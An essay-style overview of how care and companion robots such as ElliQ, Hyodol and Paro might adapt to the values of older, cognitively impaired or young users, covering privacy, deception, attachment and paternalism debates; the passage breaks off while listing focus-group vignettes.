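# How Social Robots Should Adapt to the Values of Vulnerable Users

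## Social robots, vulnerable users and the idea of adapting to a person's values

A social robot is a machine with a physical body whose main purpose is to interact socially with people or to help people interact with one another. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications on the care of older people, uses a similar definition. This excludes on-screen avatars, which have no body, as well as exoskeletons and cleaning robots, whose main purpose is not social. Many users of social robots are old, ill, disabled or very young. Their values differ from person to person, and engineers and ethicists have begun to ask how far a robot should adapt to those differences.

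A socially assistive robot is a social robot meant to help its user through social interaction, such as reminding or coaching, rather than through physical work. Feil-Seifer and Matarić explained the idea using the example of stroke in their 2005 conference paper, *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*. In one of the most effective forms of stroke rehabilitation, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened limb but never touches them. A robot could do some of this coaching with less physical risk than a machine that moves the patient's arm. Feil-Seifer and Matarić also held that these robots, unlike those built for company or fun, succeed only if the interaction leads to measurable progress in areas such as recovery or learning. Usage still varies. For instance, Leineweber and colleagues keep "socially assistive" for robots that mediate between people.

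### The main types of robot

Paro is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal. It has sensors under its soft white fur, and it moves its head and flippers and cries like a seal when someone strokes it or speaks to it. It doesn't talk, which suits people who have lost much of their own speech to dementia. Researchers have run clinical trials of Paro in dementia care.

The best-known humanoids, NAO and Pepper, came from the French company Aldebaran. NAO walks on two legs, while Pepper rolls on wheels and has a tablet on its chest. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, Aldebaran gave both robots curved white surfaces and made them shorter than adults so that they would not seem threatening. Aldebaran reportedly filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and the Chinese firm Maxvision bought its core assets that July (The Robot Report, *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran,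 including Nao and Pepper*, 2025). Maxvision's new French subsidiary, Maxtronics, now develops and sells NAO for schools, therapy, hospitals and homes for older people.

ElliQ is a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, compares it to a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it can act without waiting for a command. It can light up and speak when its user walks in, suggest stretching exercises or remind them about medicine. Moxie, a small robot with an animated face, used conversation and games to help children practise social skills until its maker, the American company Embodied, closed.

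Some robots give both social and physical help. Lio, from the Swiss company F&P Robotics, is a padded arm on a wheeled base that moves around care homes, hands people objects and talks with them. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that some say looks like a coat rack. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room of Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with dementia, and prompts him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water.

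### Use in 2026 and the effect of language models

Vulnerable people already use social robots, but adoption is uneven. One of the larger deployments is in South Korea, where the company Hyodol sells a soft, childlike talking doll for older people. The company counts around 14,500 in use there, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Individuals own some, local governments rent out others, and nursing homes have some too. In the United States, Washington state now pays for the robot ElliQ through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots with people who have Alzheimer's disease (Euronews, *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s*,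 2026), and an Italian hospital has a 1.2-metre robot that can fetch water and guide patients to treatment (Digital Journal, *'Alter-Ego'*, 2026). A nursing home in Shenzhen has had robots since 2019. Even so, a market analyst quoted in Li, Chen and Yu's *How large is China’s companion robot market?* (2026) thinks large-scale use in China is still developing, although the article appeared in a state-run newspaper with an incentive to be optimistic.

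The usual argument for buying social robots is a shortage of carers. OECD's *Long-term care workers* gives an average of 5 paid care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over, the same in 2023 as in 2013. The workforce therefore grew about as fast as the older population, so the figure alone does not prove that the shortage is getting worse. But the OECD expects demand to keep rising, and low pay and hard conditions already make the jobs difficult to fill.

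Until a few years ago, most social robots spoke from scripts written by developers, and a user who strayed from the expected topics got a stock reply. A language model, software that composes new replies from patterns in a very large body of text, removes that limit. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) finds that developers usually add the model to an existing robot such as Pepper or NAO and leave the software that moves the body largely as it was. The robot can then talk about almost anything but do little more than before. Hyodol's doll uses ChatGPT for open conversation alongside scripts that the company's head based on interviews with older people.

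In one geriatric day-care unit that Qiu and colleagues describe, users' rating of a robot's usability rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 as its developers refined it and added a language model. Older Swedes had a worse experience with a robot running GPT-3.5, which interrupted them, answered slowly, repeated itself and gave outdated information. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones probably make far fewer errors of language and fact. But a better language model will not necessarily stop a robot from mishearing a frail voice in a noisy room, because the fault often lies in the speech recognition.

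A scripted robot could learn little about what its user cared about because the user could only answer prewritten questions. A robot with a language model can interpret a remark like "I don't want my daughter to worry" and act on it, but it can also say things that no developer has read.

### What a body adds to a conversation

Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked why their field should use a robot rather than a tablet if the robot never needs to touch anybody. They pointed to the human tendency to see goals and intentions in even the simplest moving object, but conceded that nobody had yet shown how this leads to better therapy or learning. AAAS's *Socially Assistive Robotics* (2017), a later abstract for a scientific meeting, makes the stronger claim that the body is central to what makes such robots effective.

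Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment in dementia care that compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot. People talked readily with all three (verbal engagement was above 94% in each case), so a robot body was not needed to get them talking in that setting. They also found the robot harder to use, because they had to remember its name to address it.

A robot's physical presence changes the user's position. The robot is in the room even when nobody has chosen to use it, and if it speaks first, the user has to turn it away. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old ElliQ user whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. He also says that it is "like you have somebody living with you". A robot in a living room or bedroom can also watch and listen for most of the day, so it can gather far more information than its user chooses to tell it.

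Hyodol's robot doll asks its user to pat its head or hold its hand. In the version that one district of the city of Uijeongbu gave to people living alone, holding the hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. A frightened person can easily use this alarm, but the doll's sensors detect much the same thing when someone calls for help as when someone holds its hand out of affection.

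### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, illness, disability or dependence makes it harder for them to judge, refuse or leave an interaction. A person may have only one of these difficulties, and a robot's designers need to take a different kind of care with each.

A person with dementia may forget that they agreed to something or that the robot is a machine. But they usually have values they have held for decades, which they can often still express and which relatives may remember. They can be very confused one evening and clearer the next morning, so a test of their understanding on the day the robot arrives shows little about what they will understand at other times.

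A young child has no history of settled values to consult, because the child's values are still forming. A robot that adapts to those values will also influence them. Parents decide on the child's behalf, and a description of what matters to a six-year-old may be out of date within months.

A therapy patient, such as an adult recovering from a stroke, may understand the robot well but find it hard to refuse, being tired, eager to recover and dependent on the clinic that supplied it. Treatment also depends on some pressure. A robot coach that gives up at the first complaint won't help the patient, so it cannot treat every "no" as final, though it must treat some that way. The groups overlap, since a child with autism may also be a therapy patient.

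Vulnerability can also change over time. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user in The Star's report, worked for years as a hairdresser and raised a daughter alone. After major back surgery, Bang fell into severe depression and spent hours in pain staring at the ceiling. Niemiec is ten years older, but he mows his own lawn and sends his robot away when he has had enough of it. Judging by age alone, one would wrongly consider Niemiec the more vulnerable of the two. Circumstances also matter, because a robot is much harder to switch off when it is someone's only company all day than when that person has several visitors.

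### Values, preferences and clinical needs

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Privacy and independence are examples. A preference, such as wanting the radio on this morning, matters less and passes more quickly. A clinical need is something a health professional judges necessary for a person's health, whether or not the person wants it.

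One of Zhong and Schmiedel's examples shows how a person's preferences can conflict with their values. A nursing-home resident may like having a robot help turn on the light but also care a great deal about managing alone, and relying on the robot for small tasks could slowly erode that independence. A physiotherapist might add that the resident needs to get out of the chair several times a day. A robot that learned only from the resident's most frequent requests would learn to help with the light but overlook the resident's independence and need to move.

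Value adaptation means changing a robot's behaviour to fit the values of the individual it serves. This requires a value profile, a stored model of which values the user holds and how the user ranks them. Most of what developers now call personalisation changes only the robot's style. Qiu and colleagues list as examples remembering earlier conversations, adjusting the timing of replies, using a culturally fitting voice and choosing content the user likes. Two robots could have the same gentle voice and both remember the name of the user's dog, yet respond differently when the user skips a pill. One might inform the nurse, while the other only gives a second reminder.

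Value adaptation, style adaptation and safeguards affect a robot's behaviour in different ways. Suppose a robot scores each possible action on each value, multiplies each score by the weight the user gives that value, and takes the action with the highest total. Informing the nurse scores +1 for health and −1 for privacy, and keeping quiet scores the reverse. If a user gives health a weight of 2 and privacy a weight of 1, informing the nurse totals 2 − 1 = 1 and keeping quiet totals −1, so the robot tells the nurse about the pill. If the weights are swapped, it keeps quiet. Value adaptation changes these weights, while style adaptation changes only how the robot carries out the chosen action. Safeguards forbid some actions and require others, such as calling staff in an emergency, regardless of the user's value profile. Real values may not trade off against each other on a single scale, as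 they do in this example.

Style is not always innocent. When its user comes home, Hyodol's doll says that it has waited all day and asks to come along next time. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, gave the doll a dependent character because many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for others and feel empty once nobody needs them. That may well be true of many users. It is also a judgement about what users value, made once and for all of them, and a woman who prizes her freedom to go out gets the same greeting as a woman who longs to be needed. (Whether such lines deceive people, or tie them too closely to a machine, is a moral dispute of its own.)

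### A resident, her daughter and the robot

In this invented case, Ruth is 84, lives in a care home and has early dementia. Every evening the robot on her table sends her daughter Helen a summary of Ruth's meals, sleep, mood and visitors. One afternoon Ruth tells the robot to stop telling Helen about her day.

Existing products are close to this. Fierce Healthcare reports that ElliQ now has an app for caregivers, and that it can detect changes in behaviour and alert clinicians that an assessment is advisable. Hyodol's doll lets adult children and social workers follow an older person's daily routine remotely, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*.

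Ruth may want privacy, and she may also want to have some news left to tell Helen when Helen rings. Helen lives far away and cares about her mother's safety, and perhaps she agreed to the care home only because of the evening summaries. The staff have a duty of care and little time, and Helen will telephone them if she hears nothing. But they may object to the summaries too, if one mentions that nobody answered Ruth's bell for forty minutes. The manufacturer chose what the robot reports by default, and it has customers besides Ruth. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to change its pitch from how ElliQ helps older adults to how it helps a health plan. Feil-Seifer and Matarić foresaw the problem in 2005, when they wrote of robots "serving many masters".

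People within the same party can also disagree. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked professionals about a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop when the person asked. Caregivers thought watching was part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity and autonomy.

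If the robot just obeys Ruth, it has to guess whether she meant today or for ever, and whether she meant everything or only the visitors. She may be cross about a quarrel she will have forgotten by supper, or she may have asked for the summaries herself last month. Helen may take the silence to mean that all is well, even if her mother has stopped eating.

A fixed rule does no better. If the robot always reports, it disregards the wishes of an adult who can still express them, and Ruth will probably learn to say little in front of it. A robot that needs her fresh consent for every report could not report a fall that left her unable to speak.

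A better response starts by asking Ruth what she wants kept private. The robot might then drop the information about her mood and visitors, keep an alert that she has agreed to, and ask a member of staff to talk with her if she seems confused about it. Sometimes a design change makes a conflict much less intense. After the bathroom study, the developers turned to software that uses the movement of a person's joints and does not store camera images.

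The hard part is still deciding what the safeguard should cover. There is a good case for having one. The South Korean city of Daejeon gave monitoring robots to 1,000 older people living alone, and one robot drew attention for saving its user's life, according to The Korea Times' *Competition heats up to attract elderly users in AI robot market* (2025). But a safeguard that covers only falls would miss three days of uneaten lunches, while one that alerts Helen to every change of routine would in effect restore the evening summary. Ruth's value profile can't be used to choose a point between these extremes, because the safeguard has to apply whatever the profile contains. Somebody else has to make that choice and be able to justify it to Ruth.

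## Arguments over deception, attachment and autonomy

Hyodol's doll tells its returning owner that it has waited all day, though it has no experience of waiting. Some owners may enjoy hearing this, and a robot that adapts to its user's values might learn to say more such things to them. Whether it should do so depends on what, if anything, is wrong with the pretence. If the only problem is that some people dislike it, a value profile is enough to address that, but if the pretence wrongs even the people who welcome it, a safeguard is necessary.

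### Hazards and opportunities in the literature

Leineweber and colleagues sorted the ethical points in the 248 publications they reviewed into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. Many of the points come in opposed pairs. A robot may protect an older person's privacy by helping where a nurse would otherwise intrude, or invade it by collecting health data. It may free people from depending on carers but leave them dependent on a device that can break down. It may provide company or deepen isolation. Deception, however, appears only as a hazard among the effects on people receiving care. It is also among the unsettled questions, because some benefits, such as reduced stress, may be easier to achieve if carers accept some deception.

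The review cannot settle whether deception for a user's benefit is acceptable, and does not claim to. That would require testing the arguments themselves, but the reviewers neither weighed them nor judged their quality, because ethics has no agreed method for doing so in a review. The same table can therefore list both a worked-out argument and a passing worry. Counting mentions would not help either, since after the first 100 publications the reviewers mostly recorded only new points. They searched the databases in early 2023, too soon to catch much about robots that run on language models. They also warn that much of the debate still consists of "speculative hope and fear".

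### Sparrow's argument against robot pets

In the early 2000s Sony had sold some 90,000 of its robot dog AIBO, which its advertising described as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Researchers were suggesting that such machines could comfort lonely old people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought this misguided and unethical. The argument in Sparrow (2002), *The March of the Robot Dogs*, runs roughly as follows:

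1. A lonely person gains much from a robot pet only by believing, consciously or not, that it has feelings for them.
2. That belief is false.
3. A benefit that rests on such a false belief does not make a life go better, because people want to be loved and not merely to think that they are.
4. It is wrong to encourage the belief in someone, whether one intends to or only foresees it.
5. So it is wrong to make robot pets, or give them to lonely people, as companions.

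To support the third step, Sparrow imagines connecting one's grandparents to a virtual reality machine. They believe that they are going to parties and skiing downhill, while they lie in a drab nursing-home room and see almost nobody. Sparrow thinks few people would accept this, even if the grandparents came to prefer it. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), written with the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow, extends the argument from pets to any robot that offers emotional care. It adds that deceiving people for their own good treats them as objects to manage. The objection does not apply to robots given as toys, so a robot dog can be a gift like a television or a spinning top, unless the giver can foresee that a grandmother will treat it as a real pet.

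If all this is right, no value profile can license a robot's show of affection, since the machine wrongs its willing users too.

The first premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that most owners know their pet is a robot, and infers that anyone who truly loves one must hold the false belief subconsciously. On this reasoning, every report of affection is evidence of delusion, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it. Raffaele Rodogno's *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* instead compares affection for robots to feelings about fictional characters. A reader can weep for Anna Karenina without believing, at any level, that a woman has died. Sparrow might answer that no reader relies on Anna for company every evening. That difference is real, but it concerns dependence, not belief. Some benefits also don't require belief. Sparrow grants that stroking warm artificial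 fur might relax people much as stroking an animal does.

The third premise is easier to defend, but the virtual reality machine replaces a whole life, while a robot seal may fill half an hour of a day in which a nurse and a son also visit. The argument is therefore much stronger against a robot that is somebody's main company than against one that is a small part of it. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) considers an extreme future in which robots alone look after the very old. He calls it a dystopia because, he argues, welfare includes objective elements as well as happiness.

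### Deception without intent

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception occurs whenever a robot's appearance or behaviour leads someone to think that it is sentient, or more capable than it is, whatever its makers intended. They consider it wrong when it harms individuals or society, for instance when misplaced trust leads a family to leave a vulnerable person in a robot's care. Sparrow and Sparrow quote Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, as saying in 2005 that any appearance of emotion in machines would be "all trickery and illusion".

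Judging deception by its harm allows harmless illusions, but the Sparrows' position does not. This difference affects how one would apply a published principle that forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users. Prescott argues in *Robots are not just tools* that if every companion robot deceives, as the Sparrows hold, one could use the principle to condemn all of them. Under the Sharkeys' test, a regulator would have to ask how a particular robot affects its users.

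A robot's maker chooses its eyes and voice and can find out before selling it what people come to believe. That seems enough to hold the maker responsible, even if one objects that "deception" is the wrong word because appearances can mislead without anyone deceiving us, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

A harder problem is that harm can be slow and difficult to trace. If a resident's friends visit less often over two years, it is hard to know whether the robot caused it. The test also misses wrongs that do no apparent harm. If staff laugh among themselves at a woman who tucks her robot seal into bed, they treat her with disrespect, even if she never finds out and sleeps better with the seal.

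### Placebos and kindly untruths

Defenders of benevolent deception compare a robot's show of affection to a placebo. They argue that a doctor may sometimes give a patient a sugar pill without saying what it is, because it makes the patient feel better. If that is permissible, they say, so is the robot's show of affection, which has the same effect.

Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, defends the first step. Deception can undermine autonomy by subjecting one person's will to another's, but Pugh argues that placebos need not do this. A patient who wants relief from pain and gets it has reached her own goal, even though she misunderstands how. However, an American Medical Association policy requires doctors to tell patients if they believe a treatment is a placebo, according to Relias Media's *Placebos*. The analogy therefore starts from a disputed practice.

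The comparison with prescribing a pill is also incomplete. A doctor prescribes a pill for a particular complaint and can stop, whereas a companion robot acts fond of its user every day on behalf of a company that may earn more the longer this continues.

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, makes a more careful case. He starts with users who misunderstand how a robot works, examines how deception affects their trust and autonomy, and derives four criteria for when it is permissible. He argues that deception meeting these criteria is in some cases even the right thing to do. Trust matters because users rely on the same robot for comfort and for facts. If Ruth, the care-home resident with early dementia, finds out that her robot tells everybody it missed them, she may not believe it when it next tells her which tablet to take.

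### What a robot can deceive about

A robot might falsely tell Ruth that her daughter Helen called, seem glad to see Ruth, or turn its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that critics too often fail to distinguish between such cases. He calls the lie about the call external state deception, because it concerns the outside world, and would judge it by the same standards as a human lie. On this view, it would be acceptable for a robot to lie to Ruth only when it would be acceptable for a nurse to do so.

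The gladness is superficial state deception, in which a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. It includes emotional deception, which means leading a user, by design or by accident, to believe that a robot has feelings it does not have. Danaher denies that this is usually deception at all:

1. Nobody can observe another's feelings directly, so we have to judge by behaviour.
2. Facts about biology or brains do not outweigh behaviour that is consistent and complete.
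3. So a person may treat a robot's care as genuine if the robot consistently and completely behaves as though it cares.
4. So a show of feeling is not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

He offers this as a claim about evidence and takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. For the second step, he points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and whose feelings nobody dismisses.

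But a dog's whimper is good evidence of feeling partly because we have no better explanation for it. Hyodol's doll behaves as if it needs its user because its maker deliberately gave it a dependent character. A language model raises a similar difficulty, since it learned its affectionate phrases from people who had felt affection, and would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. Danaher's standard is also demanding, because it requires a robot to behave consistently. A robot that says it cares about its user but does nothing when she stops eating fails that standard, so the argument does little to defend a doll that merely greets its user affectionately.

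The concealed camera is an example of hidden state deception, which hides a capacity the robot has. Danaher considers this the most serious kind of deception in a companion robot and calls it betrayal. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. A company that markets a robot as a friend invites its user into a thick relation and should accept those duties. Danaher illustrates the danger with Cyrano de Bergerac, who woos Roxane through another man's good looks. The example shows why one should ask whose motives any robot's signals serve.

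Danaher holds that it makes sense to speak of betrayal only if a robot's friendship can be real. But someone who thinks such friendship is always fake can still object that the company abused the user's real trust. Danaher also notes that lawyers and trustees owe loyalty to people without being their friends. The Sparrows could condemn secret recording as deceit, and the Sharkeys could condemn it for the harm it does. A ban on secret recording is therefore one of the easier safeguards to defend, since the case for it does not depend on what robots feel.

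### Dementia, childhood and knowing pretence

Some users know that the robot is pretending and enjoy it. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares machines that create illusions with stage magic, where the audience enjoys seeing a coin vanish without believing that it has ceased to exist. Sparrow's first premise is false for such a user, and the robot may pretend as much as she wants. But her enjoyment of the pretence does not mean that she accepts things she is unaware of, such as a microphone.

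Dementia can lead people to believe what they would otherwise only pretend. Leineweber and colleagues note that people with cognitive impairments sometimes mistake social robots for living animals or humans. In such cases, Sparrow doesn't need a theory of the subconscious to argue that users are deceived. But he also relies on a weak duty to see the world accurately, and people can't have a duty to do what illness prevents. Correcting the mistake may only cause them the same small grief every day. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* asks whether good intentions towards patients with dementia justify giving a robot the ability to deceive, but leaves the question open.

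A reasonable course is to let a woman cuddle the robot seal as she pleases and to answer honestly if she sincerely asks whether it is alive. How far staff should play along beyond that depends on the person. A retired judge who hated being humoured and a former actress who loved make-believe would probably want different treatment. A value profile could record such preferences, perhaps with help from a proxy (a relative, guardian or carer who decides or answers for the user).

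Small children are a difficult case because their idea of what counts as alive is still forming. The psychologist Gail Melson, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), thinks children who grow up with such technology are acquiring hybrid categories between living and non-living things. A child who calls a robot dog "sort of alive" may therefore not simply have a false belief that an adult can correct.

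In 2002, Sparrow considered My Real Baby, an interactive doll with 15 "emotional states", and saw no new ethical issues beyond those of ordinary toys and television. That view is harder to defend for a robot that can hold a conversation and tell a lonely child that it is her best friend. She is still learning what a friend is, whereas an old man told the same thing has decades of friendships to compare it with. This is a reason for stricter limits on what a child's robot says about its feelings, and the child's delight in hearing it is only a weak reason against them.

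### Attachment

An emotional attachment to a robot is a bond strong enough that losing the robot could cause distress. It can form without deception, since people grow attached to things they understand well.

The argument for encouraging a bond is that a robot coach or companion helps only while its user keeps responding to it, and people respond longest to what they are fond of. A robot that is meant to help should therefore try to win affection. Some people may also have no human company to lose. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker, whom Leineweber and colleagues quote, argues that for many older people in a pandemic the alternative to a robot companion is isolation.

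A user can be fond of a robot without becoming attached to it. A stroke patient can enjoy working with a robot that tells jokes, do the exercises for six weeks and return the robot without feeling sad. A course of therapy with a fixed end needs that degree of fondness and would gain little from a stronger bond. Such a bond is easier to justify when the robot's purpose is companionship, but the objections to it are also more serious in that case.

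One objection is that robots will displace people. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and argue that managers under that pressure will use robots to replace staff, even if the designers hoped to give staff more time. Replacing even a cleaner can remove the person a resident talks to most. A rule on minimum staffing could prevent such replacements, but attachment makes the prediction more plausible, since a resident who seems happy with her robot gives a busy manager or son a reason to visit less often. Leineweber and colleagues also find it odd that advocates say social robots will free carers for social contact, when the robots are designed to provide or support that contact.

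Attachment also exposes users to loss. Dogs die, and hardly anybody thinks that is a reason never to keep one. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes an admirer of robot pets who likes the idea of one that "doesn't die in a dozen years". But Sony ended the AIBO product line in 2006, though many owners thought of their robots as family. Unlike a dog, a robot companion can be lost because of a business decision that affects all its owners at once. It is fair to ask a company that has encouraged the bond to plan for its end.

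The UnHerd article also objects that a robot dog makes no demands on its owner. In 2006, Sparrow and Sparrow argued that this poses a dilemma for designers. Friends and animals hold our interest partly because they have their own, often inconvenient, needs. A robot that makes no demands will soon bore its owner, but a demanding one lacks the convenience people bought it for. They thought no robot then in existence could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. The devotion of AIBO's owners suggests that this was too pessimistic, but measuring how attached people become requires field studies.

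### The robot as moral avatar

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the fairly modest risk. Misselhorn uses this case in *Machine Ethics in Care* to examine the method of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of building ethical principles into machines. The method scores each response on respect for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Accepting the refusal scores +2, −1 and −1, while continuing to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. With equal weights the totals are 0 and 1, so persuasion scores higher. If autonomy counts double, the totals are 2 and 0, and acceptance scores higher. The weights therefore determine the result, and the Andersons rely on ethics experts to set them.

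Misselhorn objects that this is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Her reasoning can be put like this:

1. Reasonable people weigh moral values differently, and no expert has the authority to weigh them for everyone else.
2. Many decisions in home care mainly affect the person receiving the care.
3. So, in those decisions, a robot should use that person's weights.

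Misselhorn calls a robot that adapts to its user's values in this way a moral avatar, a representation or extension of the user's moral character. Critics may worry that people who hand moral decisions to a machine give up part of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar would decide only where its user cannot, for example when the user is about to forget to take medicine, and that the user could always overrule it. It might protect autonomy better than relatives and carers, who are tempted to impose their own views.

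The second premise applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Even Ruth's evening summary affects Helen and the staff. Misselhorn also restricts the proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. The limit is sensible, but it means that the users best able to correct a robot get the one that follows their values most closely. Ruth may soon no longer be one of those users.

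Sparrow and Sparrow raise a different problem. When an old woman tells the cleaner where she wants her armchair, a person takes her wishes seriously, and this recognition is part of what makes the choice feel like her own. A robot can move the chair but cannot give her this recognition. They may well be right, although a cleaner can also ignore her. It is worth having both a machine that does what she asks and a person who listens to her, and more of one does not make up for losing the other.

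### Wishes shaped by low expectations

Poor treatment may shape how a user ranks their values. Preferences formed by deprivation or low expectations, such as an old person's belief that they do not deserve good care, are called adaptive preferences. For example, a man might never ring for help at night because nobody came when he rang in his last care home. His robot might record that he values independence highly and stop offering to call anyone. It would appear to respect him while preserving the effects of the neglect.

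Misselhorn's proposal has a partial defence because it starts from a fixed list of values. The list is drawn from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which asks what people need to be able to do and be to flourish. Nussbaum and Sen both worried about people who learn to want little. But the avatar's user still sets the weights, so a listed value can count for almost nothing. To protect the man who never rings, the designers would have to add a minimum weight that his ranking cannot lower.

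The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, because carers can dismiss any inconvenient wish as something the person has merely learned to settle for. A fair test has to offer the person something better and see whether they still have the same wish. Staff could look in on the man every night for a fortnight, promptly and cheerfully, then ask him again, and they should believe him if he still wants to be left alone.

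Sparrow and Sparrow propose a similar test for policy. They would ask older people whether they prefer a robot to realistic alternatives, rather than to nobody. Those alternatives include human care for fewer hours or a campaign for more public money. They suggest a deliberative poll, in which a representative group questions experts at length before voting. They expected such a poll to reject most of the proposed uses of robots in aged care, though that was a guess. Their point also applies to Jecker's argument. A robot may be better than isolation, but that is the right comparison only if nobody could have arranged a visit.

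### When fixed standards are paternalistic

Misselhorn thinks some fixed standards are not paternalistic, even if experts have no authority to weigh a person's values. She would have a robot disregard a user's wish to offend or injure others, and switch itself off if a malfunction made it unsafe. Her main example of paternalism is a robot that imposes a healthy lifestyle on someone who does not want one.

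The charge is strongest where a standard overrides a competent adult on a matter that mostly concerns that adult. It has little force against a rule that protects other people. It is also weak against a ban on hidden recording or a guarantee that the user can switch the robot off, since these help people run their own lives. Emergency calls are a harder case, because a robot that calls an ambulance may overrule a man who has clearly said he doesn't want one. The best defence of requiring the call is that a robot often cannot tell a considered refusal from confusion or unconsciousness. That defence weakens if the man discussed the matter with his doctor last week and put his decision in writing.

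### Values in the care relationship

Care ethicists question whether the values a robot should serve are all found in the user. Aimee van Wynsberghe applied care ethics to robots in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), drawing on the political theorist Joan Tronto. In this view, good care requires attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so and attention to how the person responds. Because these exist in what people do for one another, van Wynsberghe asks how a robot would change a particular practice. In one of her examples, a nurse who lifts a patient while wearing a powered suit still touches the patient and sees her face, whereas a robot that lifts by itself can do so without a nurse in the room.

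Leineweber and colleagues discuss Misselhorn's distinction between goal-oriented and practice-oriented care. Goal-oriented care aims at an outcome, such as bringing someone a glass of water, while practice-oriented care includes the exchange between the people involved. A robot may do well at goal-oriented care, but most writers on the subject think it cannot provide practice-oriented care. Two people can therefore agree on everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it cares well.

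Some critics go further and say that old people who prize their independence have misunderstood what matters in care. Misselhorn rightly finds this patronising. But van Wynsberghe's approach does not depend on the claim, because attention to how a person responds includes noticing that she wants to be alone. Some people would rather have a machine than a nurse help them in the bathroom, and the care relationship may be better for it, as Leineweber and colleagues also note.

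For Ruth, care ethics changes the question from what the robot should send to how she and Helen want to keep in touch. The robot could offer to ring Helen after supper so that Ruth can tell her own news, which neither a silent robot nor a nightly summary would achieve. This approach helps less if Helen is domineering and Ruth wants to be free of her, because Ruth may then need protection from the relationship and somebody to take her side.

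## Interviews and surveys on what users, families and staff value

Most of the debate about robots in care has been among philosophers. A smaller number of researchers have asked older people, relatives and care staff what they would want from a robot, often by describing a conflict and asking how it should be resolved. The answers can show which compromises people would accept, and whether the people who would live with a robot agree with those who would care for them, but they cannot prove that a practice is right.

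### Six values, with autonomy first

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, ethicists at the University of Warwick, proposed six values for robot companions of frail older people who live alone and can still make their own decisions. Autonomy is being able to choose one's goals and how to pursue them, and independence is being able to act on those choices without much help. Enablement is gaining or regaining the abilities needed for daily life. Safety is protection from harm, privacy is a limit on who can observe or learn about a person, and social connectedness is regular contact with other people.

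These values often conflict. A woman who has the robot fetch all her drinks is exercising her autonomy but may lose some of her independence. Sorell and Draper therefore ranked the values and put autonomy first, reasoning from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but nobody thinks this entitles her to choose his friends. To justify treating an older man differently, one would have to show that age has made him less able to run his own life. Poor mobility is not enough, and neither is some forgetfulness, since forgetful forty-year-olds keep the right to decide for themselves.

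Safety is another obvious candidate for the most important value. Sorell and Draper accept that a robot should refuse a suicidal request, but they deny that safety should generally take priority, because most risks are much smaller. An old woman may prefer a week of bruises to staying in her chair, and she should be free to turn off the robot's reminders about her walking frame. This argument is persuasive for the users they had in mind, but it does not help much with advanced dementia, where the person's ability to decide is in doubt.

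### Four stories about a robot at home

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) analysed 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to find out whether other people would rank the values in the same way. Each group consisted of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or paid carers. The study was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project that was adapting the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a home companion.

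The groups discussed four invented people:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to move about. She ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window, then tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing once a month with his only friend. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum.
- Nina, 70, has become rude since a stroke, so her robot withholds help until she says please.
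- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through his robot. After a fall that left him on the floor for hours, his daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, and they want to block the poker site.

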